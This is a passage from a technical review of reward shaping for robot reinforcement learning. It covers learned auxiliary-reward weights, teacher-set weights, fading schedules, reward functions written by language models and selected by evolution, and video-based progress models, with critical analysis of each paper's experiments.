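If the robot had found no primary reward, the first factor would be zero and η would stay the same. The method therefore can't find an auxiliary reward that leads a robot to its first success, except by luck.

Zheng and colleagues used a neural network that took in the observation and action and output an auxiliary reward between −1 and 1. Their agents scored higher than controls trained only on the primary reward in all 15 Atari games, and by more than ten percent in nine of them. But the researchers reported their agents' results with the best of up to 24 settings for each game, while the controls used default settings, so selection may account for some of the gain.

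They also trained five simulated robots, all with the same settings. To make the task harder, they gave the primary reward only once every 20 steps. Averaged over ten runs, the learned reward helped four robots, but the fifth, a four-legged "ant", did worse than its control. When they trained the policies on the learned reward alone, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The learned reward had evidently captured much of the task. Under the framework, this kind of training counts as reward replacement, which the standard results on policy invariance do not directly cover.

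*Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (Zhang, Stadie and Ba, 2020) writes out the full gradient and shows that Zheng and colleagues' method keeps only one of its terms. The method leaves out the effect of the auxiliary reward on earlier policy updates. An auxiliary reward may therefore get little credit for sending the robot to a distant room where it will find something useful only after many more updates.

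Their alternative feeds some of the reward network's weights into the policy network. The policy then depends directly on the reward, so the program can differentiate through that connection instead of through the history of updates. On several simulated robots, this method performed better by the end of training than either Zheng and colleagues' method or training without a learned reward, though on a number of the tasks it was not ahead during the first half of training.

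### Learning how much to use a given reward

A designer often has an auxiliary reward already but doesn't know whether it helps. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, keep the designer's reward f and learn only its weight z:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

The weight, z, can differ from one state or action to another, and it can be negative. The researchers tried three ways of estimating the gradient for z. The first gives the policy the current weights as an extra input, so the program can calculate directly how the policy responds to them. The second differentiates through the latest policy update, as Zheng and colleagues do. The third does the same but also keeps a running record of how earlier updates depended on the weights, which takes more computation.

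Most of the tests used a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The primary reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. The researchers first added a helpful reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. In the version with discrete actions, learners with only the primary reward kept the pole up for about 170 steps, while those with the added reward reached almost 200. The learned weights stayed positive.

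They then reversed the auxiliary reward, so that the learner lost 0.1 for straightening the pole. Learners that simply added this to the primary reward did badly throughout. With a continuously variable force, two of the three gradient methods recovered to about 180 steps, close to the control, and the third reached 130. With discrete actions, the same two methods did better than the control. All three methods made the average weight negative, which turned the penalty back into a reward.

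This test is easier than it sounds, because the "harmful" reward still contains useful information and only needs its sign changed, as a NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) pointed out. A further test used random rewards between −1 and 1, which a sign change cannot fix. The best results were about 170 steps with continuous actions and 150 with discrete ones, both somewhat below the controls, so the methods limited the damage from a useless reward but did not eliminate it.

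The researchers also tried learning a single weight for all states. This worked better than any of the three methods when the auxiliary reward was helpful in every state or reversed in every state. Weights that varied by state did better when the reward was helpful for a pole leaning right and reversed for a pole leaning left.

In another experiment, the auxiliary reward penalised five simulated robots when the average torque on their joints exceeded 0.25, a limit that earlier researchers had used as a safety constraint. On the one-legged hopper, two of the gradient methods reduced torque at first, then increased it again and earned a much higher primary return than learners that applied the penalty in full. Hu and colleagues present this as success in ignoring an unhelpful reward. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how this affected the safety that the penalty was meant to provide.

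The outer loop maximises only the primary return, so it will weaken or reverse any conduct term that lowers that return. A designer who wants to keep such a term has to fix its weight or include it in the outer loop's objective.

These methods don't guarantee policy invariance. Another reviewer noted that they preserve the best behaviour only in the limit, and only if learning in the outer loop goes well enough. Hu and colleagues replied that when neural networks represent the policy, learning a good policy seems more important than invariance. The reviewer disagreed, because designers try to make the original reward match their goals as closely as they can.

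Gradients can be combined with a potential function. *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2021) trains a potential on a set of related tasks, such as different mazes. The program looks for starting parameters from which one gradient step brings the potential closer to the optimal values of any particular task. On a new task, it continues to adjust the potential as the robot learns. This worked better than hand-designed shaping on grid mazes, but the designer needs similar tasks to train on.

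### A teacher that sets the weights

Wang and colleagues' method doesn't require any derivatives of the robot's learning process. It uses a second reinforcement learner, the teacher, to set the weights of auxiliary terms that the designers have chosen. The robot's own learning program is the student. The teacher's problem has the same parts as any other reinforcement learning problem:

- Its state is a record of recent weights, the student's recent primary reward, and the student's recent reward from each auxiliary term.
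- Its action is a new list of weights, each between 0 and 1.
- Its reward is the primary reward that the student earns with those weights.

In the experiments, the teacher's state had 7 numbers when there were three auxiliary terms and 9 when there were four. This matches a record of just one round. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The teacher chooses weights based on its state.
2. The student acts in the environment, and the program calculates its shaped reward from these weights.
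3. The student updates its policy on the shaped reward.
4. The program adds the weights and the resulting rewards to the teacher's state.
5. The teacher updates its own policy on the student's primary reward.

The teacher can switch off a harmful term but, unlike Hu and colleagues' methods, can't reverse it. Training the teacher is also difficult because the student's primary reward tends to rise during training whatever the weights are, so the teacher has to estimate how much of each rise its weights caused.

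Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot drove through narrow corridors. It received a reward of 20 for reaching the target, with auxiliary rewards of 2 for progress and 1 for keeping a safe distance from obstacles, and an auxiliary penalty of 2 for collisions. In the second, a vehicle crossed steep, rough ground. It received 1,000 for reaching the target, with auxiliary terms for progress, speed, stalling and excessive tilt. The researchers also drove a real one-tenth-scale vehicle over a course of rocks.

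| Auxiliary weights | Success in corridors | Success off-road | Real off-road trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the teacher | 82.67% ± 1.95 | 76.67% ± 2.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Fixed by an expert | 80.32% ± 1.98 | 34.44% ± 9.56 | 2 of 5 |
| Random | 76.15% ± 2.74 | 12.22% ± 6.85 | 1 of 5 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. In the corridors, the teacher's advantage over the expert weights was 2.35 percentage points, not much more than the spread of the results, but the student reached 80% success about 35% sooner. Off-road, the teacher's students did far better than those trained with expert weights, whichever of the paper's two figures is used for the latter. The paper describes success with expert weights as peaking at about 20% in training but lists 34.44% in the final comparison.

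However, the expert weights may have been a weak comparison, since a conventional planner with no learned policy succeeded in 53.33% of the off-road runs. The real trials agree in direction with the simulation, but there were few of them. If the teacher's and the expert's policies were equally reliable and three of their ten combined trials failed, all three failures would come from the expert's policy about 8% of the time.

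The comparison with random weights shows that changing the weights isn't enough by itself. But no run used the teacher's final weights from the start, so the teacher may have helped mainly by finding better weights than the expert's, rather than by changing them at the right times. There was also no control run with only the primary reward, so the results don't show how much the auxiliary terms helped.

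The method, which is named after training wheels, kept its auxiliary rewards throughout training. In the off-road task, the weight for progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and the weight for the tilt penalty rose from 0.47 to 0.55 before falling to 0.42. The weights for speed and for avoiding stalls both rose to 0.65. Nothing in the method pushes the weights towards zero, and the final policy is trained on a shaped reward that still includes all four terms.

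This could change which behaviour is best, as with AutoRL's reward for keeping away from obstacles. If the robot in the corridors earns its safe-distance reward at every step, with a weight of 0.5, standing in an open spot for 40 steps earns as much as reaching the target. The student's primary reward would then fall, which gives the teacher an incentive to lower the weight.

The method also makes no distinction between auxiliary terms that help the robot learn and those that govern how it should behave. Wang and colleagues count a corridor run as successful only if the robot avoids collisions, yet they include the collision penalty among the auxiliary terms, so the teacher can reduce its weight to zero. In the off-road task, the teacher's reward does not include keeping the vehicle level. In simulation, vehicles trained with the teacher pitched by 6.06 degrees on average, compared with 5.33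 with the expert weights, and rolled by about the same amount. The real vehicle rolled much less with the teacher's policy, at 4.8 degrees against 9.12, but again over only five trials each.

### Fading and gating

If an auxiliary term is only a learning aid, the designer can specify in advance that it should shrink. *Fading* lowers its weight as training goes on or as the robot improves. *Gating* gives this reward only under certain conditions, such as when the robot is failing.

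Fading can break the cancellation that makes potential-based rewards safe. If the weight falls between a gain in potential and the matching loss, the robot pays back less than it received. To prevent this, the program can apply the weight to the potential rather than to the reward:

F = γρ′Φ(s′) − ρΦ(s)

Here ρ is the weight when the robot arrived in s, and ρ′ is the weight when it arrived in s′. This is Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials, with ρΦ(s) as the potential. The difference is small if the weight hardly changes within an episode.

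Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, combine fading and gating. After each episode, a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, receives frames from the attempt and writes a structured comment on what went wrong. Other networks convert the comment, the goal and the camera images into lists of numbers that the program can compare. The auxiliary reward r̃ is positive when the camera image comes to match the goal and the comment more closely. The total reward is

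r = r_task + mρr̃, with ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

The gate m is 1 when the task reward is negative and 0 when it is positive. P estimates the robot's competence on a scale from 0 to 1. With limits of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, ρ would be 0.5 for a complete beginner, 0.18 when P reaches 0.8 and 0.1 for a perfect robot. Because ρ_min is greater than zero, the guidance never disappears.

P is the larger of two numbers: a running average of the success rate, and the square of the share of recent steps that brought the robot closer to the goal. If 90% of the robot's recent steps bring it closer but it never completes the task, P is still at least 0.81, so the robot loses most of its guidance while it still needs help.

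The auxiliary reward is based on changes in potentials, but it isn't policy-invariant because the program passes each change through tanh, which compresses large values more than small ones. Ignoring discounting and scaling, ten gains of 0.1 add about 1.00 to the total reward, while one loss of 1 subtracts only 0.76. A robot could in principle gain reward by approaching the goal slowly and retreating quickly.

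Chowdhury and colleagues did include a primary-only control. The table gives average success rates on simulated manipulation tasks. The middle column is for FuRL, an earlier method that also takes rewards from a vision-language model.

| Tasks | Primary reward only | FuRL | LAGEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, fixed goals | 37.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Meta-World, random goals | 49.8% | 64.6% | 70.4% |
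| Fetch | 34.2% | 44.2% | 51.7% |

The gains over the control are large. The paper reports relative improvements over FuRL of 5.3%, 9.0% and 17%, which amount to 4.0, 5.8 and 7.5 percentage points. None of the methods learned to insert a peg. On the fixed-goal tasks, a simpler method that took its auxiliary reward from a pretrained vision-language model averaged a 28.0% success rate, lower than with the primary reward alone. In a separate test on a few of the tasks, success fell when the researchers removed the changing weight ρ, so the fading seems to contribute to the result.

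The general theory offers limited help with methods like this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* limits its statements about policy invariance to methods that add a term to the primary reward and leave that reward in place. Even then, invariance holds only if the added term has a suitable form. The paper also reports little theory on how a changing reward interacts with neural networks, stored experience, or value estimates that build on earlier estimates. How fast a reward can change before learning becomes unstable is still an open question.

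### Learning the task first

Conduct terms need the opposite schedule, because they hinder learning early in training but have to shape the trained robot's behaviour. Freitag and colleagues' two-stage curriculum therefore starts with the weight w of the conduct terms at zero and raises it later. This increased success on four simulated manipulation tasks from 62.1% to 97.6%.

The program switches to the second stage when the base reward levels off. To detect this, it fits a line to the reward's recent history, using a method that gives less influence to outliers, and checks whether the slope is close to zero. The base reward must first exceed 1.5 times the average for random actions, because performance is also flat before a robot has learned anything. After the switch, w rises steadily to its target over 200,000 steps.

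Changing the reward during training would normally make the rewards stored with old moves out of date. Freitag and colleagues therefore store the base and conduct rewards separately and calculate their weighted sum each time the program reuses a move. The robot can then learn about smooth or efficient motion from experience it collected before those qualities were rewarded. When the researchers instead deleted the stored moves at the time of the change, training was less stable, though the final performance was similar.

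The timing of the switch made little difference unless it came too early. Switching after 250,000 steps gave worse results than switching later or using the automatic rules, which all performed similarly. Even the early switch did better than using the full reward from the start. Two alternative rules waited for the robot to reach a fixed standard, either in its base reward or in a measure of how well the policy had fitted its value estimates. On a task with a simulated swimming fish, the robot never met either standard, so these rules never added the conduct term.

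The curriculum also helped in other environments. On a simulated mobile robot, average success rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. Across 12 standard control tasks with an added penalty on large actions, the average base reward rose from 0.419 to 0.594, and the average full reward rose from 0.637 to 0.690. The gains were largest on tasks that robots trained on the full reward hardly learned, while the full reward fell slightly on some other tasks. All the experiments were in simulation.

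For the mobile robot, Freitag and colleagues kept the bonus for reaching the goal at its full value of 10 throughout. Raising w in the weighted sum reduces the weight of the base reward, and one of the two learning algorithms had trouble learning the task when the bonus was part of that reward. The researchers also left out a penalty for collisions, because they had found that it mainly hindered exploration and didn't improve the final policies. Collisions still end the episode, so a robot that crashes loses its chance of the bonus.

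A curriculum can't fix a reward if the full reward favours the wrong behaviour. When the conduct terms had a weight of 0.75 on the manipulation tasks, success was close to 0% with or without the first stage. Freitag and colleagues found that their method works best when the robot can learn the task but the conduct terms interfere with the exploration it needs. They also cite an earlier study of self-driving trucks by Pathare and colleagues, who added reward terms in three stages and found this largely ineffective.

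## Reward functions written by language models and selected by evolution

In most methods so far, an engineer supplies the reward terms and a program searches for good weights. A *large language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, can also write the terms. Since 2023, researchers have put such models inside an evolutionary outer loop.

### The loop

1. The designer gives the model a description of the task in words, along with the parts of the simulator's code that define the available variables, such as joint angles and object positions.
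2. The model writes several reward functions as computer code. Each returns the total reward and the value of every term in it.
3. The computer trains a new policy in simulation on each function.
4. It gives each policy a task score, such as the share of attempts that succeed. This is the fitness.
5. It picks the function with the highest score and sends the model its code, its score, and a record of how the value of each term changed during training.
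6. The model writes a new batch based on that function, and the process returns to step 3.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this loop. The record in step 5 helps because a single score doesn't show which term is at fault. When the researchers sent the model only task scores, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

One of their examples is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version added a reward for the right orientation to the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip. Since it added the distance instead of subtracting it, the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A later version fixed this and added a penalty for turning the object too fast:

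R = 0.5 R_orientation + 0.3 R_distance − 0.2 P, with P = exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if the turning speed ω is above 0.5, and P = 0 otherwise

This penalty has its own mistake, of a kind that doesn't stop code from running. The penalty is largest just above the limit and shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.19 per step at a speed of 0.51 to about 0.001 at 1.5.

### Eureka and human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as walking and flying, and 20 required two robot hands to work together. Each search had five rounds of 16 candidates, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so they tested up to 400 reward functions for each. They compared the results with rewards the benchmark designers had written by hand.

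Eureka's main result was that it outperformed the human-written rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 in total. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could test hundreds of candidate rewards against the score used for the comparison, while each task had only one human reward. A search over the weights of the human rewards, as in AutoRL, would have been a useful control.

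Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively but still worked much better than them. When the researchers started the search from a human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

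### What the model adds to evolution

Genetic programming changes code at random, whereas a language model can infer what a variable means from a name such as "fingertip_pos", and how it might relate to the task. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a measure of how much this helps. On a task with a robot hand, the best of the first 16 reward functions, before any evolution, scored 16.6, compared with 11.4 for the human-written reward. On a walking task, the best of the first 16 scored 4.8, compared with 6.3 for the human-written reward.

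Some of this knowledge may come from human-written rewards in the models' training data. Ma and colleagues used benchmarks released around or after GPT-4's training cut-off, but newer models, including the one Chang and colleagues used, may have been trained on the human-written rewards for these tasks.

A reward function that a model writes in one attempt can also make agents perform worse. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes a control trained on the primary reward alone, mostly on grid worlds. In a small room with a gap in a strip of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with the primary reward alone, but only 38.2% with the model's first reward. After up to three revisions, they succeeded 54.4% of the time, still less often than the control. In a harder task with a key and a locked door, revised rewards raised success from 2.3% to 97.6%.

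Training and selection still work as in older evolutionary searches, and repeated rounds seem to work better than a single large batch. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat one round of 32. In Chang and colleagues' pen-handling experiments, five rounds of eight candidates led to 75% success, while three rounds of 16 led to 65%. The evidence from the grid worlds is weaker, because revision had no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons when the first prompt already listed typical mistakes.

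In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue that Eureka isn't properly evolutionary, because it builds only on the best function of the latest round and discards the others. If a round goes badly, the next one starts from a worse function. REvolve instead keeps several populations of reward functions. The language model writes each new function by mutating one term of a parent function or combining terms from two parents.

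Chang and colleagues keep the five best functions found so far and give the model three roles. As an "Explorer" it tries unusual terms, as a "Guardian" it makes small changes to steady the best function, and as an "Evolver" it combines two good functions. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the last. They compared this method with others, using the same language model and 80 candidates for each:

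| Reward | Walking | Turning an object in the hand | Opening a cabinet | Average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Human-written | 6.33 | 6.94 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Eureka | 6.59 | 4.93 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| REvolve, without human feedback | 4.43 | 8.16 | 0.72 | 1.85 |
| R2E | 7.26 | 8.96 | 1.00 | 2.49 |

The last column rescales each task so that the primary-only control scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. The cabinet task dominates the average because the human-written reward hardly worked there. Without that task, R2E would average 1.36 and Eureka 1.13. R2E would still rank above Eureka, but its lead over the human-written reward would be much smaller than in the full average.

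Language models are better at choosing the terms of a reward function than at choosing its numbers. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* identifies this as a weakness of searches that rely on the model alone, and optimises the strength of each term separately. It also measures how much the model's answers agree with one another, to skip redundant candidates before simulating them. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) similarly evolves the structure in a population of reward functions and sets the parameters with a separate procedure. In tests on several robot control tasks, it outperformed human-designed rewards and other automatic methods. Tuning the numbers separately brings back the kind of weight search that AutoRL performed, but with terms from a language model.

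### EvoNav and the cost of training

Every candidate reward function in Eureka needs its own training run. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces the training required when the robot has to cross a crowd. The simulated area measures 12 by 12 metres and contains up to 20 pedestrians, who avoid one another but don't react to the robot. The search keeps eight candidates and has three stages.

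The first stage trains no robots. It uses 100 recorded scenarios with ten robot trajectories in each, some good and some bad. Simple rules rank the ten trajectories at each moment by success, progress and collisions. The candidate reward function also ranks them, by the total reward each would have earned. The candidate's score is

S = average over scenarios and moments of ρ(rank by rules, rank by reward)

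where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Over ten generations, the model produces new candidates in three ways:

- The *mutation* prompt contains a good function and notes on its weaknesses, and asks for a minimal change that fixes one of them.
- The *crossover* prompt contains two functions and asks for one that merges the safety features of the first with the efficiency of the second.
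- Occasional random restarts keep the candidates from becoming too similar.

In the second stage, the program trains a small policy on each candidate for 8,000 steps and measures how it behaves. The model then edits the code in response, with instructions to keep terms that work and avoid rewards that hardly vary from one moment to the next. The program runs this cycle 16 times. In the third stage, it runs the cycle three times with full policies, each trained for 10 million steps.

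The search therefore needs 24 full training runs, compared with 232 if all 29 rounds used full training. The second stage uses about 1 million steps in total, a tenth of one full run. Zhao and colleagues put the cost at $4.81, against $18.02 for CARD, an earlier method. CARD filters candidates before training but trains a full policy for each one that passes.

The search starts from a hand-written seed function that gives 10 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision. The published code computes the third term, which looks like a reward for progress, from the robot's distance to its start and the length of its last step. It does not use the goal's position, so a robot standing still 6 metres from its start, in any direction, would earn 12 per step. The search still found rewards that work, so it can evidently recover from a poor seed function.

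Zhao and colleagues compared the result with Eureka, CARD and the hand-written reward of CrowdNav++, an existing navigation system. The four versions used the same network and training procedure. These results are for pedestrians who vary in size and speed and may change their destinations:

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Time intruding on pedestrians' predicted positions | Average closest distance |
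|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 0.44 m |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 0.44 m |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 0.42 m |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% | 0.42 m |

EvoNav's robot reached its goal more often and had 43% fewer collisions than a robot trained with the hand-written reward. Most of the gain in success came from the first two stages, which take less compute than the third. Rewards from the first stage alone led to 90.1% success after full training, and rewards from both led to 92.9%. The third stage added only 0.3 points, less than the spread of the results, but it reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%.

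With the evolved reward, the robot also spent nearly twice as much time where pedestrians were about to walk as it did with the hand-written reward. When the pedestrians were more predictable, it spent almost three times as much (8.9% against 3.1%). These averages show the opposite of the behaviour in Zhao and colleagues' illustration of the evolved reward, where the robot keeps well away from crowds.

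The first-stage rules cover only success, progress and collisions, but the search could have used this information in the later stages. There, the language model received the figures for intrusion and distance and ranked the candidates itself, with no fixed weight for either figure. A designer who cares about conduct therefore has to measure it and also state how much success to give up for it.

### Conduct that the task score leaves out

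The problem can be worse when a task score measures only success. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, point out that a simulated robot can often raise its score by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so selection favours reward functions without safety terms. When they tried Eureka's result on a real four-legged robot that was supposed to run at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track, the robot did not move forward.

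Their remedy is to add a safety instruction to the prompt, asking for reward terms that encourage stable and smooth motion. After the reward search, they test the resulting policy with different values for friction, mass and other physical quantities to find the range of each in which it still works. The language model uses these ranges to decide how much to vary the quantities during final training, so that the robot can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world.

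| Reward | Variation of physics in training | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka without safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| Eureka with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| Eureka with safety instruction | Chosen by engineers | 1.35 |
| Eureka with safety instruction | Chosen by the model, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
| Human-written | Chosen by engineers | 1.32 |

The first two rows differ only in the safety instruction, which apparently turned a useless policy into a working one. The third and fifth rows use the same variation of physics and have almost the same speed, so DrEureka's advantage over the human design seems to come from the choice of physics and not from a better reward. The human-designed version was also trained for a range of speeds, which may have put it at a disadvantage in a test at one speed.

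On a second task, a real robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. The best of DrEureka's 16 policies turned it by 9.4 radians, against 3.2 for the human-designed policy. On average, the 16 policies turned it by 4.7 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed one never dropped it. The method also trained a four-legged robot to walk on a yoga ball, a task that had no human-written reward. The robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a tether for support, and for over four minutes in an outdoor run.

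The safety instruction changes the reward functions the model writes, but the winning one is still chosen by task score. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a written instruction may not be enough. A simulated humanoid was instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's prompt included the same instruction, but the robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target, which counted as a success.

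Lee and colleagues select reward functions by how the robot behaves. A vision-language model divides the instruction into subtasks, watches videos of each trained robot, scores every subtask from 0 to 1, and describes what went wrong. The method selects the reward function with the highest average score, and the model revises it using the descriptions. In the package task, the robot trained this way pushed the package as instructed. Averaging still allows trade-offs between subtasks, since a robot that does three of four perfectly and ignores the fourth scores 0.75.

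Lee and colleagues tested the method on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. On the tabletop tasks, both the new method and Eureka followed instructions well, perhaps because short tasks leave less room for unwanted solutions. On the humanoid tasks, their success rates were comparable, but the new method followed instructions more closely. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it succeeded less often than Eureka on some tasks. GPT-5 guided the search, and another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, judged behaviour in the final comparison. The two models may share blind spots, so human viewers still need to confirm the size of the improvement.

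Two of the other projects did ask people for their judgments. In the *Eureka* experiments, one version replaced the automatic training record with comments from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run. Twenty people unfamiliar with the work compared videos of this robot with one trained on the best ordinary Eureka reward, which had been selected by speed. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

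Hazra and colleagues use human preference as the fitness score. In each generation, ten people each watch 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better behaviour in each pair. An Elo system, like the one that ranks chess players, converts the choices into scores. People also tick boxes to show what they liked or disliked, and the model receives this feedback when it rewrites the code.

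The researchers tested this on simulated driving, a running humanoid, and a robot hand that had to open a door. New evaluators compared the final policies:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
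| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a method with a lead of d points is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the comparisons. The first two rows use the same kind of search with different feedback, and the gaps between them correspond to shares of about 57% for driving and 60% for the other two tasks. Human feedback made a moderate improvement on all three tasks, and it helped with both search methods. It also raised the score on a hand-designed measure of the task, so viewers weren't simply choosing behaviour that looked better but succeeded less. The results come from only two random seeds, because each generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

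People can judge only what a video shows. They can easily spot a throw or an unsteady gait, but they may miss excessive motor torque. Preventing it still depends on the reward terms that the language model happens to write.

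## Auxiliary rewards learned from video, demonstrations and past successes

Reward functions written as code usually refer to exact quantities that a simulator supplies, such as an object's position. A real robot mostly has camera images, so researchers also train *progress models*, which estimate from images how far a task has advanced, and turn the estimates into reward.

### Training a progress model

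The simplest training data are videos of successful attempts. If a video has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the labels rise steadily to 1. A neural network learns to predict the label from the images and a written description of the task. Nobody has to score the frames by hand, but the videos show no failures. The network may learn only to give a high score when the arm is near the goal, even if the arm has just dropped the object.

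In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made examples of failure from videos of successful attempts. Sometimes they kept the video but changed the instruction, so a robot that had put a pepper in a pot seemed to have failed to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the robot finished the task. Language models proposed the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejected examples whose scores didn't fit. Together with real attempts that people had scored, this gave about 45,000 training examples.

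The resulting model, also called RoboReward, takes a task description and a video of a whole attempt. It outputs one score at the end, from 1 for no progress to 5 for completion. On 2,831 test episodes with scores that people had checked, the smaller of its two versions was off by 0.85 points on average. When trained without the artificial failures, it was off by 1.45.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model that again takes video and a task description. After every frame, it estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. The training data contain over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Most failures have no progress labels, because it is hard to say how far a failed attempt got. The model therefore also learns from pairs of videos, predicting which one completes the task better.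 A pair may contrast a success with a failure, the right task with a different one, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. Training minimises the sum of the errors in progress, success and comparison.

With progress labels alone, the model's progress estimates correlated closely with time (0.93) on successful videos from unfamiliar settings. But the model was poor at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts, scoring 0.31, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding the comparisons raised the ranking score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the correlation with time hardly changed. A high correlation with time on successful runs is therefore weak evidence that a progress model will recognise failure.

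### Why waiting can pay

The training program still has to convert progress Φ(s) into a reward for each step. If it pays Φ itself, a robot that stops just short of the goal keeps collecting reward. Paying only the change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), looks safer because a robot that stands still earns nothing. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, show that discounting brings the problem back. As with the simulated humanoid, the plain change equals true potential-based shaping plus a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′). If the attempt never ends, the shaping part adds up to −Φ(s₀), so the total is

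−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The robot can't change Φ(s₀), so this reward favours spending as much time as possible in states with high progress. A finished task has the highest progress, so a robot that can finish reliably should still do so, but the reward can discourage finishing when the attempt is risky.

Suppose a robot holds a part just above its slot, where its progress is 0.9, and γ is 0.99. It can wait there forever or try to insert the part. An attempt has a 40% chance of success, and success earns a completion reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the attempt fails, the part falls out of reach and progress drops to 0 and stays there.

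| Reward | Return for waiting | Return for trying |
|---|---|---|
| Completion reward only | 0 | 0.4 |
| Completion reward plus progress at every step | 90 | 0.8 |
| Completion reward plus the change in progress | 0 | −0.1 |
| Completion reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 once the task is complete | −0.9 | −0.5 |

When the auxiliary reward is the plain change in progress, trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. The discounted version subtracts 0.009 for each step the robot waits, for a total of 0.9. Trying is then better than waiting by 0.4, the same margin as with the completion reward alone.

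Tan and colleagues therefore add the discounted difference to a completion reward:

r = r_complete + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is ordinary potential-based shaping with a progress model as the potential. Liang and colleagues instead use the progress value itself as the reward and do not claim policy invariance.

### Robo-Dopamine's model and results

The progress model in *Robo-Dopamine* compares two moments of an attempt. It receives the task description, images of the start and of the finished task, and images of both moments, from several cameras where possible. People first divided the training demonstrations into subtasks by marking key frames, and progress rises by the same amount for each subtask. The model then learns to predict the relative change

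H = (Φ_after − Φ_before)/(1 − Φ_before) if the robot advanced, or (Φ_after − Φ_before)/Φ_before if it fell back

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half the remaining distance, so H is 0.5. Falling back from 0.8 to 0.6 loses a quarter of the progress made, so H is −0.25. Chaining many such predictions always keeps the progress value between 0 and 1, whereas errors in plain differences could add up to a value outside that range.

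Chained predictions can still drift, so Tan and colleagues average them with two other estimates, one comparing the current images directly with the start and the other with the goal. An optional check gives a new estimate less weight when these two comparisons disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. The chained estimate depends on the robot's path, so the same state can have different progress values on different visits. The rewards still cancel, provided the program uses one progress value per visit, as with the changing potentials described earlier.

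The training data came from about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. For each new task, the researchers adapted the model with one more human demonstration. They then compared robots trained on the full reward with robots trained only on a sparse reward for success:

| Reward | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Episodes needed | Success, 8 real tasks | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
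| Sparse | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

"Episodes needed" is the number of episodes a robot took to reach 80% of its own final success rate. In simulation, shaping reduced the episodes needed by about 30% and hardly changed the final result. The gain on the real robot was much larger, but the real-world sparse-reward robots used a different training method, ConRFT, so the reward may not explain all of the gain.

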